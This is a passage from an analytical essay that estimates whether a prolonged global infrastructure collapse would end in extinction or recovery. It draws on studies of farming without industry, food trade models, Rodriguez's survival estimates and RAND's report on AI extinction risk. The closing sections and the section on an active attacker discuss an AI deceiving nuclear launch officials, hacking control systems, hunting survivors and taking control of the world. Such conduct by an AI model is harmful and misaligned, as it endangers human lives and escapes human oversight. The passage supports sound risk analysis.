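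Grain stocks also vary with the season. FAO measures them just before each country's new harvest, when they are lowest, so silos in the northern hemisphere would be fuller during an outage in October than during one in May. The grain may also not be where it is needed. In November 2026 FAO forecast that world cereal stocks would rise by 1.8%, largely because wheat was accumulating in Russia and Ukraine, where exporters had trouble shipping it.

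By the second year, the shortages reach the farms. Factories have made no fertiliser or pesticide for a year, the diesel has run out, and nobody can get parts for a broken tractor.

### How much the harvests would shrink

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, mapped the likely crop losses place by place. They studied maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world into cells about nine kilometres across and collected data on each cell's yields, climate, soil and use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. Then they fitted a statistical model of the form

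ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

where each x is an input or a local condition and each β measures its effect. Because the model uses the logarithm of the yield, taking away a given amount of an input reduces the yield by a fixed percentage, whatever the other inputs are.

Moersdorf and colleagues removed the inputs in two phases. In the first year, farmers still have diesel for their machines but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide, left over from earlier production. Irrigation that needs powered pumps stops at once. People slaughter most livestock, which leaves less manure. From the second year on, these stocks are gone, and farmers work with draft cattle, whose manure is the only fertiliser.

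| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Soybeans do fairly well in the first year because they hardly need fertiliser, as bacteria in their roots take nitrogen from the air. But the machines stop in the second year, and the loss of machinery alone can reduce soybean yields by 36%.

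Yields fall most in the most industrialised farming regions. In North America and Oceania, they fall by about 30% in the first year and by almost 48% later. In Europe and South America, the loss grows from about 25% to 44%, and parts of central Europe lose up to 75%. Averaged over both periods, Asia loses 32% and Africa 26%. Farmers who use little fertiliser or machinery today lose less, though they also tend to grow less food per hectare already.

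These estimates of the losses are probably too low. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked worldwide data on seeds, tools and farmers' skills, and they expect most of the missing factors to increase the losses. Most maize, for example, grows from hybrid seed bred to perform well for a single year, so farmers who had to save their own seed would get poorer crops. Another weakness is that the method compares farms that use many inputs with farms that use few, where farmers already have the animals, tools and habits they need. A farmer who suddenly lost the use of a tractor would probably get a lower yield than one who had never owned one.

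The results for rice and for Africa need particular caution. In the model, rice yields rise by more than 10% when farmers use no pesticides. Moersdorf and colleagues find this surprising and think it may come from faults in the data. The model also overestimates yields in places where they are very low today. Both errors make the losses look smaller.

The first-year figures also depend on farms getting nearly all the diesel. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's diesel stocks are equivalent to 147 million tonnes of oil, and that farming uses 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. The stocks would therefore keep farm machinery running for about 16 months. They reserve petrol for essential transport, but most lorries, trains and ships don't run on petrol. If transport took half the diesel, the farms' share would last only eight months, and some farmers would run out before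 bringing in a harvest.

A much milder loss of inputs has already happened. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted energy and fertiliser supplies in 2026, and FAO expects the year's output of nitrogen fertiliser to fall. Yet on 4 December FAO forecast a cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes, only 1.7% below the previous year's. The world can evidently absorb a modest shortage for a season. The full effect may not appear until 2027, though, because high fertiliser and fuel costs are now influencing what farmers plant. Farmers facing a shortage can also choose to pay more for fertiliser or use less of it, but they would not have that choice if the factories had stopped.

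### How much food countries could still import

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) puts the losses from the second phase into a model of world trade in the same four crops. The model is a network of countries, linked by the tonnage each sold to the others in 2022. If a country's yield falls by 30%, all its exports fall by 30%.

Most countries lose a quarter to a half of their food imports. Typical losses are 20% to 30% for wheat and rice and 20% to 40% for soybeans, but some African and European countries lose 40% to 60% of their wheat imports.

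Jehn and colleagues compared the loss of industry with a loss of sunlight after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. They chose that amount because it reduces the median wheat yield about as much as losing industry would. After the war, most countries lose 50% to 100% of their food imports. Cold and darkness hit the big northern exporters hardest, including the United States, Canada and Russia, and leave Australia as the only major exporter of wheat. Losing industry reduces yields more evenly around the world, so most countries keep their usual suppliers, but those suppliers have less to sell.

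That makes infrastructure loss the less damaging of the two disasters for trade, but only if smaller harvests are the whole problem. Jehn and colleagues did not model export bans or the loss of transport, and they think transport failures could make infrastructure loss the worse disaster. Their model also makes the optimistic assumption that a country's exports fall only in proportion to its harvest. A country that grows 100 tonnes of grain, eats 70 and exports 30 would still export 18 tonnes after losing 40% of its harvest, even though it had grown only 60 tonnes and its own people need 70. A real government would probably stop all exports, and its customers would lose everything they used to buy from it.

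### Whether there would be enough calories

A rough calculation shows whether the world could feed itself without industry. Denkenberger and colleagues give the pre-industrial yield as about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare per year, and the world harvests crops from about 1.5 billion hectares. Dry food supplies about 4 million kilocalories (kcal) per tonne. For 8.2 billion people:

1.3 tonnes × 1.5 billion hectares = 1.95 billion tonnes a year

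1.95 billion tonnes × 4 million kcal ÷ 8.2 billion people ÷ 365 days ≈ 2,600 kcal per person per day

This appears to meet the average person's need of about 2,100 kcal a day, but it doesn't subtract waste, seed or animal feed. Both of the main inputs also need checking.

The area is about right but includes land that might not help feed people in a long outage. Milling MEA's *Global harvested crop area hits 23-year high as cereals, organic farming expand* reports an FAO figure of 1.49 billion hectares harvested in 2023. That figure includes cotton, coffee and tobacco, and it counts a field twice if it bears two crops in a year. Many second crops need pumped water. Counting each field once gives a smaller area. FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) puts all cropland at about 1.6 billion hectares, but some of that grows no crops in a given year. According to FAO's *Land statistics and indicators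 2000–2021*, 165 million hectares lay fallow in 2021 and another 144 million were temporary meadow and pasture, which left about 1.27 billion under crops.

The yield is less certain. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an earlier paper for it, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, but that paper does not contain the figure. It puts the world's food production at about 3.8 billion dry tonnes a year and pre-industrial productivity at 60% below today's, which together imply 1.5 billion tonnes, or only about one tonne per hectare. Moersdorf and colleagues' losses, which average roughly 45% across the four crops once stocks run out, would leave more food.

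| Assumption | kcal per person per day, before seed and waste |
|---|---|
| 1.3 tonnes per hectare on 1.5 billion hectares | 2,600 |
| 1.3 tonnes per hectare on 1.27 billion hectares | 2,200 |
| Production of 3.8 billion tonnes falls by 60% | 2,000 |
| Production of 3.8 billion tonnes falls by 45% | 2,800 |

Farmers must keep some of the crop as seed, and some will rot. Cole and colleagues assume that people could halve today's post-harvest losses of about 35%. If a tenth of the crop went for seed and 17.5% of the rest spoiled, 2,600 kcal would fall to about 1,900, and the range in the table would become roughly 1,500 to 2,100. Draft animals could live mostly on straw and other residues, so feeding them need not take much more of the crop.

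This is less reassuring than the conclusion Cole and colleagues reached in 2016, that pre-industrial farming could meet 115% of human needs. The world's population has since grown by about a tenth, which alone removes most of the margin. Production would probably be close to the minimum people need or somewhat below it. With so little to spare, any failure to move food from where it grows to where people live would leave some of them starving, and Cole and colleagues' figures suggest that a lot of food would have to be moved.

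| Continent | kcal per person per day without industry | Months of stored food |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 7,400 | 13.2 |
| North America | 5,500 | 9.7 |
| South America | 3,300 | 5.0 |
| Asia | 2,200 | 3.4 |
| Africa | 1,800 | 1.7 |
| Europe | 1,300 | 6.9 |

Cole and colleagues consider moving 440 million people out of Europe and Africa in wind-powered ships, mostly to North America, though they think other sources of food would probably make this unnecessary. Moving the food would be easier. Raising every European from 1,300 to 2,100 kcal a day would take about 54 million tonnes of dry food a year, around a tenth of the weight of cereals that countries now trade. It would be hard to load and sail the ships without electricity or fuel, and to persuade North Americans to part with the food while they feared for their own supply.

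It is even uncertain which continents would go hungry. European wheat fields yield about seven times what they did before industrialisation, and Cole and colleagues assume that Europe would lose that entire gain, a fall of 86%. Moersdorf and colleagues put the fall for Europe at 44%. If they are right, Europe could grow more than enough food for its own people.

The number of deaths would depend heavily on how people shared the food. If the world had 80% of the calories it needed and everyone received an equal share, about 1,700 kcal a day, people would lose weight and fall ill more easily, but most adults could survive for many months. If the same food went to four people in five, who ate normally, and the rest got nothing, 1.6 billion would die, twice the number that counts as a catastrophe.

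### Whether people would adapt

The case for adaptation rests on the spare capacity in modern farming. The world has 1.4 billion cattle, or one for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, whereas pre-industrial farmers managed with one draft animal for every 7.4 hectares. People could therefore eat five in every six cattle and still have enough to pull ploughs, although few cattle today have ever done that work. Cole and colleagues also suggest planting more beans and peas to add nitrogen to the soil, composting human waste and spreading ash from waste wood. They calculate that with more farmland, fishing from sailing ships and food extracted from crop residues, humanity could produce several times the food it needs.

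People would also need water, sanitation, shelter and transport. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly everyone could have these in the short and medium term. The stored diesel would also give people time to adapt. Moersdorf and colleagues describe the first year as a chance to build carts and tools, set up new ways to communicate and learn to farm without machines.

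These studies establish what is technically possible. Cole and colleagues deliberately leave out economics and politics, and Denkenberger and colleagues think that only thousands of people know about such measures. Everyone else would have to learn about them after the internet had gone down. Denkenberger is also an author of all five studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

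Cities might instead fail before anyone could adapt. A city of 10 million people needs about 6,000 tonnes of grain a day, at 600 grams each. That would fill 240 large lorries, or 12,000 animal-drawn carts carrying half a tonne each. If each round trip took ten days, the city would need 120,000 carts. Drinking water alone, at three litres per person per day, would weigh five times as much as the grain. Carts couldn't supply a large modern city that had lost its pumps and had no clean river or wells, so most residents would have to leave within days. The countryside would have no houses or work for them, and perhaps no harvest for months.

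Denkenberger and colleagues describe a scenario in which hunger and thirst in the cities could then lead to unrest and mass migration, people stop cooperating and split into ever smaller groups, and large-scale civilisation collapses. The scenario does not come from a model, and nobody has tested it on anything like this scale.

The two cases mostly concern different periods. Adaptation would take a year or more, while the danger to cities is greatest in the first weeks, so both could be right. Many city dwellers might die before the survivors learned to farm by hand. A government could get most people through those weeks by keeping its water pumps, grain depots and a few thousand lorries running, which would take only a small part of the country's normal power supply. Its ability to do so would depend largely on having generators at those sites, fuel within reach and a working list of who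 should get the fuel.

### What a collapse would require

For an outage to lead to civilisational collapse, three conditions would have to hold together:

- **Several continents lose power at once.** Otherwise, regions that still have electricity can send food, fuel and equipment.
- **The outage lasts longer than the stocks.** Moersdorf and colleagues cite food reserves of four to seven months, and the diesel might last a year if people rationed it strictly.
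- **Something blocks repair.** The attackers might destroy equipment or keep interfering with it, or the crews might be unable to eat, travel or talk to one another.

The first condition would require an attack far beyond any on record. The second depends heavily on the third. After the Ukrainian and Iberian blackouts, engineers with intact equipment restored power within a day, but replacing destroyed equipment would take far longer. Large transformers are often custom-made, and Moersdorf and colleagues estimate the wait for a new one at 12 to 24 months, assuming the factories have power.

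The cause of the outage therefore matters a great deal. Cole and colleagues based their worst case on nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could burn out unprotected electronics, including those in vehicles. An AI-driven cyberattack would leave most tractors, lorries and generators working. Engineers could restore power to small areas by hand, starting with a waterworks or a fuel depot. A cyberattack is worse than a solar storm in one respect, because the attacker can strike again as the power returns, at least until operators disconnect the machinery from the network.

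A failure on one continent could still cause hunger elsewhere. Moersdorf and colleagues single out the United States and central Europe as places where a regional loss could set off a global food crisis, because so many countries buy grain from them. But the rest of the world would have electricity, fertiliser and ships, and could divert grain from animals to people. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that a disaster disabling a tenth of the world's industry might reduce food production by about a tenth. If it hit mainly rich countries, the people there could offset much of the loss by giving up most of their meat. Such a disaster might kill millions, particularly in poor countries that import their food, without bringing civilisation close to collapse.

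### An assumed outage has no probability

Like the Lloyd's blackout scenario, the studies by Moersdorf and colleagues and by Cole and colleagues assume that the disaster happens. Their results bear on only one of the two numbers that make up the risk:

P(catastrophe through an outage) = P(outage) × P(catastrophe if the outage happens)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a year-long worldwide outage had an 80% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. If the chance of such an outage over the decade were one in a thousand, the risk of that many people dying this way would be 0.08%. Better crop data could raise the 80% estimate to 100% at most, but the estimate of one in a thousand could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

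One of Denkenberger and colleagues' two models assumes an average chance of 0.3% a year that the world loses nearly all its industry, and the other assumes 0.09%. These figures are the researchers' own guesses, and they cover solar storms, nuclear explosions and pandemics as well as cyberattacks. The researchers knew of no quantitative estimate for a global cyberattack alone. Jehn and colleagues give a much larger figure, a chance of over 90% this century of at least one great shock to the food supply. Most of that risk comes from harvests failing in several major farming regions at once, which could happen without a power outage.

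## Judging whether collapse would end in extinction or recovery

Even a collapse that starved billions of people would leave survivors, and the long-term version of the claim depends on what happens to them. An analyst can ask only whether they would all die, which is easier to answer because biologists have a rough idea of how few people could repopulate the world. Asking whether the survivors' descendants would ever recover what was lost covers many more ways to fail, but it means guessing about thousands of years. An existential catastrophe includes permanent loss as well as extinction, so an analyst needs to answer both questions. It is a mistake to quote a low chance of extinction as if it were the chance of lasting damage.

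### What Rodriguez set out to estimate

Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, introduce Rodriguez as perhaps the person who has spent the most time studying the chance of extinction after a collapse. Her main essay asks whether collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation, without a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation first. Rodriguez defines collapse as a six-month failure of nearly all critical systems, where a failed system produces little or nothing of its usual output. Her critical systems include industrial farming and effective government but not traditional farming, so a world where villages still feed themselves can count as collapsed.

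Extinction requires a very high death toll. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group that could repopulate the world, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Even a smaller group might recover. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, which shows that a population can come through a genetic bottleneck. But those 350 people could trade with the larger societies around them, so their survival is weak evidence that an isolated group could feed itself.

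Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent from under an hour to ten hours on each topic and relied heavily on popular books and interviews with experts.

### Three catastrophes

Rodriguez describes the chance of extinction in words that stand for numerical ranges. Grilo (2022) quotes these ranges in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
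|---|---|---|---|
| People killed at the start | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Damage to roads, buildings and power lines | None | Major | Extensive |
| Climate | Unchanged | Severe cooling | Severe but temporary cooling |
| Example | A pandemic | A nuclear war | A war with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Extinction is | "exceedingly unlikely" | "very unlikely" | "fairly unlikely" |
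| In numbers | Below 0.01% | 1% to 10% | 10% to 30% |

#### Half of humanity dies

Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere in Case 1. If it did, the 4 billion survivors would use up the stored food in several months to a year, and fighting over what was left might reduce them to between 10 and 100 million. The remaining supplies could last that many people a decade. She calls this the grace period, in which people can live off the old world's supplies while they learn to manage without them.

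Survivors of a collapse could learn from subsistence farmers. There are between 1 and 2 billion of them, and Rodriguez assumes that at least a tenth could keep farming. The best evidence against her view comes from lost explorers. More than 100 fit, well-supplied men of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that survivors would have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and survival guides that cover every kind of terrain.

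Two commenters on the essay would move her estimate in opposite directions. Carl Shulman thinks the fall to 100 million people is much too pessimistic. He argues that if half of humanity died, there would be twice as much stored food per survivor, and the survivors could farm the better half of the land. He adds that neither the Black Death nor smallpox in the Americas reduced food production per survivor. David Denkenberger, who wrote several of the studies on farming without industry, thinks industry would collapse because frightened workers would stay at home. Hungry people might then hunt edible animals to extinction, so the land would support fewer hunter-gatherers than it once did. If food were shared equally among more people than it could feed, everyone might starve. He doesn't expect extinction but considers the chance too large to neglect.

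#### Nine in ten die

In Case 2, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. Temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the northern hemisphere but by only 5 to 10°C in the southern. Rodriguez expects farming to remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa. The cold would last ten years at most. Even assuming the war destroys 55% of stored supplies, she expects hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of people to survive.

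One commenter objected that even her lowest estimate, 1%, is too high, because 800 million is roughly the world's population in 1750, and farmers today have far better crops and knowledge.

#### All but one in 10,000 die

If 800,000 people survived, they might be too scattered to form viable groups. If they lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez thinks some would meet within a generation, since people gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities and can signal with fires or radios. Fear of infection could keep them apart for years, though she doubts it would keep all of them apart for a whole generation.

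Droughts, storms and disease would kill some groups, but natural disasters have never come close to killing everyone. Even in 1931, their deadliest year in the past century, they killed less than 0.2% of humanity. Rodriguez expects tens of thousands of people to remain after such shocks. One sentence in the essay calls extinction "fairly likely" in this case, but Shulman pointed out that this contradicts the surrounding text, so it is almost certainly a slip.

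She thinks the population would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, a loss of 99.999% to 99.9999% of humanity, before extinction became more likely than not.

### Why many scattered groups are hard to wipe out

Rodriguez tests her conclusions with a calculation. If survivors live in *n* separate groups, and each has the same chance *q* of dying out, independently of the rest, then

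P(extinction) = qⁿ

She applies it to 8 million survivors, one person in a thousand, and makes *q* a very gloomy 99%.

| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 800 | 10,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

The same number of people are much safer in many small groups than in a few large ones, as long as *q* stays the same. But a large group should be less likely to die out. A group of 100,000 people would have a 99% chance of dying out only if almost nothing they tried could work. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too high, though she accepts that reasonable people might disagree. Her own upper limit for a group of that size is 80%. At that limit, the chance of extinction with 80 such groups would be about one in 57 million.

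These figures depend mostly on the assumption that each group's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that the world after the collapse is equally likely to be harsh or mild for all of them. In the harsh world each of the 800 groups has a 99.99% chance of dying out, and in the mild one it has a 98.01% chance. The average is still 99%, but in the harsh world all 800 groups die out 92% of the time. Because the groups now share the same conditions, the overall chance of extinction rises from one in 3,000 to about 46%.

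Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation between groups would make her figures too low. She argues that the correlation would be weak, because a polluted river or a local epidemic can't reach people on another continent, and travel would be rare. This is persuasive for local accidents, but survivors would still share the climate, any lasting pathogen and perhaps the same mistakes, such as eating their seed grain. Her estimate of 10% to 30% for Case 3 is far higher than most versions of the calculation give, so she evidently doesn't rely on the calculation alone.

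### If the attacker is still active

An attacker, unlike a drought, can search for survivors, which would undo the protection they get from being scattered. The fires and radio signals that help survivors find one another would also reveal their position, and each group that grew large enough to rebuild would become a target. An attacker able to hunt survivors everywhere would simultaneously raise every group's chance of dying, as in the harsh world of the example.

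A hostile state is unlikely to turn a collapse into extinction, because that would require weapons that killed its own citizens too. It could still keep its enemies from rebuilding for decades and raise the death toll enormously. Shulman thinks most of the risk of extinction from war lies in a future with far deadlier arsenals, where a single conflict uses millions of nuclear weapons, many engineered pathogens and billions of drones that hunt survivors.

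An AI system needs electricity and working computers. If it could attack only by hacking, a worldwide blackout would cut it off from most of its targets, and it could not attack a village with no machines. To pursue survivors, it would need its own power supply and some physical means of killing, such as robots or a pathogen. An AI with both could kill people without a collapse, so the deaths it caused would mostly count as direct killing.

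Survivors might also fight one another. Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but Rodriguez expects violence after a collapse because nobody would be coming to help. She thinks the violence would die down once there was enough food for those who remained. Michael Aird, another commenter, replied that leaders also fight for power and revenge, and that survivors might regain access to terrible weapons before they restored law and order. A partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one in this respect, because some groups would still be able to use such weapons.

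### The case closest to an infrastructure failure

A long outage most resembles Case 1 because it leaves the climate, soil, roads and most buildings as they were. Unlike in Case 1, however, the systems fail first and people die as a result. All 8 billion people would therefore be eating from the stocks at the start, twice as many as in Case 1, so the grace period would be shorter for most of them.

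Shulman's reassurance only partly applies if an attacker keeps the power off. He expects survivors to run the best power stations and water plants, and in that case they couldn't. His other points hold. Crops already in the fields would still ripen, and he estimates that the world's livestock could supply hundreds of billions of person-days of food, enough to feed everyone for at least several weeks.

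The outage could also cause nuclear meltdowns, a danger that Case 1 leaves out. About 440 civilian reactors depend on cooling, and many rely on backup generators if the grid fails. Staff could shut the reactors down, but the fuel would still need cooling long afterwards. Rodriguez expects some meltdowns in a severe catastrophe but no threat to the species. Chernobyl contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, most of it not lethally. Australia covers nearly 3 million square miles and has a single reactor.

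The death toll could be much higher or lower than the 50% in Case 1. Grilo allows for this by interpolating linearly between Rodriguez's estimates and adding some guesses of his own. For catastrophes that kill between 10% and 95% of humanity, he puts the average chance of extinction at 0.04% with neither major physical damage nor climate change, 0.3% with one of them and 2% with both. A cyberattack that left equipment intact fits the 0.04% estimate, while one that destroyed transformers across the world would be closer to 0.3%.

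His figures for even deadlier events, 25% with neither kind of damage and 55% with both, are best ignored because they don't follow from his inputs. They look like averages of the two ends of each line. If every death toll between 95% and 100% is equally likely, as he assumes, the same lines give about 0.2% and 14%.

### Whether the survivors' descendants would rebuild

In a second essay, Rodriguez asks whether humanity could survive a collapse but never recover. She drafted it in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably wrong. To be cautious, she assumes that people lose farming as well as industry.

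Farming began independently in several regions soon after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects people to reinvent it quickly. Industrialisation is more doubtful because it has happened only once. Some historians think Rome and Song-dynasty China came close, in which case it would probably happen again. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez's best guess is that a farming society would need 10,000 years to industrialise, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then adjusts these estimates for what the survivors would inherit.

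| Difference from the first time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and objects to learn from | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these together makes recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast. It would take 100 to 3,700 years on Rodriguez's best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on her pessimistic one. The genus *Homo* has lasted so long that its yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below one in 870,000. Rodriguez therefore estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance that humanity would recover before a natural disaster killed everyone.

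Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without that factor, recovery could take up to 18,000 years on her best guess and up to 165,000 on her pessimistic one. Even so, people would have about an 83% chance of lasting 165,000 years at the same yearly risk. The result is more sensitive to the yearly risk itself. The age of *Homo sapiens* alone rules out only yearly rates above about one in 14,000. At that rate, if recovery took 33,000 years, people would have less than a 10% chance of surviving that long. The true rate is probably much lower, but a small population in a damaged environment might face more danger than its ancestors did.

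This method also assumes that people who survive long enough are bound to recover. The main arguments against recovery dispute that.

#### Fuels and ores

Industrial society has already used the most accessible coal and metal. In Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?*, the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's research, warns that people easily underestimate how much they depend on fossil fuels. Making steel, brick and cement takes a lot of heat.

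Rodriguez answers that plenty of coal still lies near the surface. In 2018 one open mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. Charcoal could replace some of the coal where trees grow well, and ruined cities would be full of already smelted metal. Sulphur for making acid would be harder to find, but people could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral.

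These replies are strong if civilisation collapses once but weaker if it collapses several times, as Rodriguez accepts. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilisations over 1,000 years. In one scenario, a civilisation that regained 15% or less of its resources after each collapse went through three cycles of collapse and recovery. When it also used up those resources quickly, it went through as many as eight. These cycles show why a first recovery wouldn't guarantee a second, but they aren't a forecast, because they depend on depletion rates that the modellers assumed.

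#### An unstable climate

Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she used to, mainly because of the climate. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Every independent origin of farming came after the climate had settled, which counts against her earlier optimism.

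An infrastructure collapse would at least stop most emissions from industry and transport, and farmers could move towards the poles with crops far better than those of the first farmers. The danger would be greater if the collapse came late in the century, after much more warming.

#### Lost knowledge

People can forget how to do things even with an example in front of them. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries but could not copy the material, and islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Skills are especially easy to lose in small populations, where few pupils match their teacher and fewer still improve on what they learned.

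Neither society had anything like the world's 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 in dry countries unlikely to take part in a nuclear war, where books could last for centuries. A cyberattack wouldn't damage books, although it could cut people off from anything stored only on computers. Books are poor at teaching practical skills such as surgery, but Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that the most useful knowledge also tends to be the most widespread. For example, many more people know that germs cause disease than can perform brain surgery.

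A population would recover its size sooner than its skills. If it lost 90% of its people and then grew at about 2.2% a year, the fastest rate on record, reached in the 1960s, it would regain its old size in little more than a century.

After the atomic bomb destroyed or badly damaged about 90% of Hiroshima's buildings, trains were running again by about the second day and water pumps within days. This is an encouraging example of rebuilding, but Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, and nobody could send help after a worldwide collapse.

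### Second catastrophes and worse values

Aird's main objection to the first essay was that the survivors dying out directly had never been his main worry. He thought a collapse was more likely to do permanent harm by triggering another disaster, leaving humanity stagnant, or leading to a society that recovered its technology but had much worse values. Rodriguez had deliberately left out these outcomes, and her second essay deals mainly with stagnation.

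A second catastrophe could follow a collapse because weapons would outlast the institutions that control them. One commenter feared an economy based on scavenging, in which warlords fought over leftovers and guns were easier to find than factories. Survivors might also inherit dangerous pathogens, or return to today's level of technology with weaker treaties and more enemies. But many weapons need maintenance, specialists and a supply chain, and scattered people are hard to infect or bomb. These protections would be strongest in the first decades and would weaken as trade and industry returned, because a recovering world would regain the means to destroy itself.

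Values could get worse in less visible ways. Rodriguez regards the long life of institutions as good news, since law and scientific habits might survive. But a tyranny that took control of the food in the first winter might last just as long. Rodriguez argues against a permanent rejection of technology because she thinks every surviving group would have to reject it, and a worldwide ban would be hard to enforce without advanced technology. A worldwide tyranny would be hard to maintain at first for the same reason, though less so once technology had recovered.

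It is also hard to define a worse outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki count a civilisation as recovered if people can regain the capacities needed for a viable future, even if they don't recreate today's institutions or technology. They add that a collapse can be recoverable even if humanity is permanently disempowered in some other way. MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, recommends a talk by Karim Jebari on how similar a recovered civilisation would be to one that had never collapsed, and calls the question crucial and neglected. Nobody has produced an estimate of that similarity comparable to Rodriguez's work on extinction.

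Aird rightly objects that most of the risk comes from indirect routes. An infrastructure failure has well below a 1% chance of causing extinction directly, but there is no similarly reassuring evidence about the indirect routes. That doesn't make them likely, because each would have to do damage that no later generation could undo.

### How often a collapse would become existential

The following ranges are judgements based on this evidence. They apply to a collapse caused by infrastructure failure, without a nuclear winter or an attacker who keeps hunting survivors.

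| How the loss becomes permanent | Chance after a collapse | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction within a generation | 0.01% to 1% | Rodriguez's Case 1 and Grilo's averages, with an allowance for dangers that all survivors share |
| Failure to rebuild | 0.5% to 4% | Rodriguez's 0.01% to 3%, raised for her later doubts about climate |
| A second catastrophe, or lasting tyranny | 0.5% to 5% | Arguments only |

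Together they give a chance of roughly 1% to 10% that a collapse becomes existential. A figure below 1% would require more confidence about the distant future than anyone can justify, and one far above 10% would require a reason to expect recovery to fail everywhere and permanently. The upper limit would be too low if the attacker were still active or if nuclear war followed the outage.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone whose estimate assumes a collapse has to state that assumption. In their formula, as applied to the infrastructure route, Q is the chance of avoiding permanent loss after a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Q would therefore be 90% to 99% for a full collapse, and higher for a catastrophe that left much of the world with its power, farms and governments intact.

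## Judging the direct route to extinction

Even a small chance of direct extinction matters a lot in the long-term comparison, because a collapse of infrastructure would probably leave survivors who could rebuild and extinction would not. Some analysts consider the known means of mass killing and ask whether any of them could kill everyone. They can check their answers against physical facts, such as the number of nuclear warheads, but they cover only the means they have thought of. Others ask whether AI could take control of the world, after which the means of killing would matter much less. They cover more of the danger but have little they can measure.

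Both approaches are needed, because one establishes what killing everyone would require and the other establishes whether an AI could ever be in a position to do it. Analysts go wrong when they treat the lack of a known method as proof of safety, or treat their assumption that a superintelligence would find one as evidence.

### RAND's test of three threats

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count a collapse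 that left survivors.

Nuclear weapons turned out to be the weakest of the three threats. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team considered three ways an AI might start such a war. A government could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could break into the control systems. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, says the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with these weapons.

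The team could not rule out pathogens. Vermeer thinks engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, but they would have to infect everyone, and isolated communities would shut themselves off. A short formula shows how much this matters. If a disease reaches a share *r* of *N* people and kills a share *k* of those it reaches, then

Survivors = N × (1 − r × k)

With 8 billion people, a disease that reached everyone and killed 99.99% would leave 800,000 alive. If it also missed one person in a thousand, about 8.8 million would survive. An AI trying to cause extinction would therefore have to go on killing after the epidemic, when few people would be left to keep its machines running.

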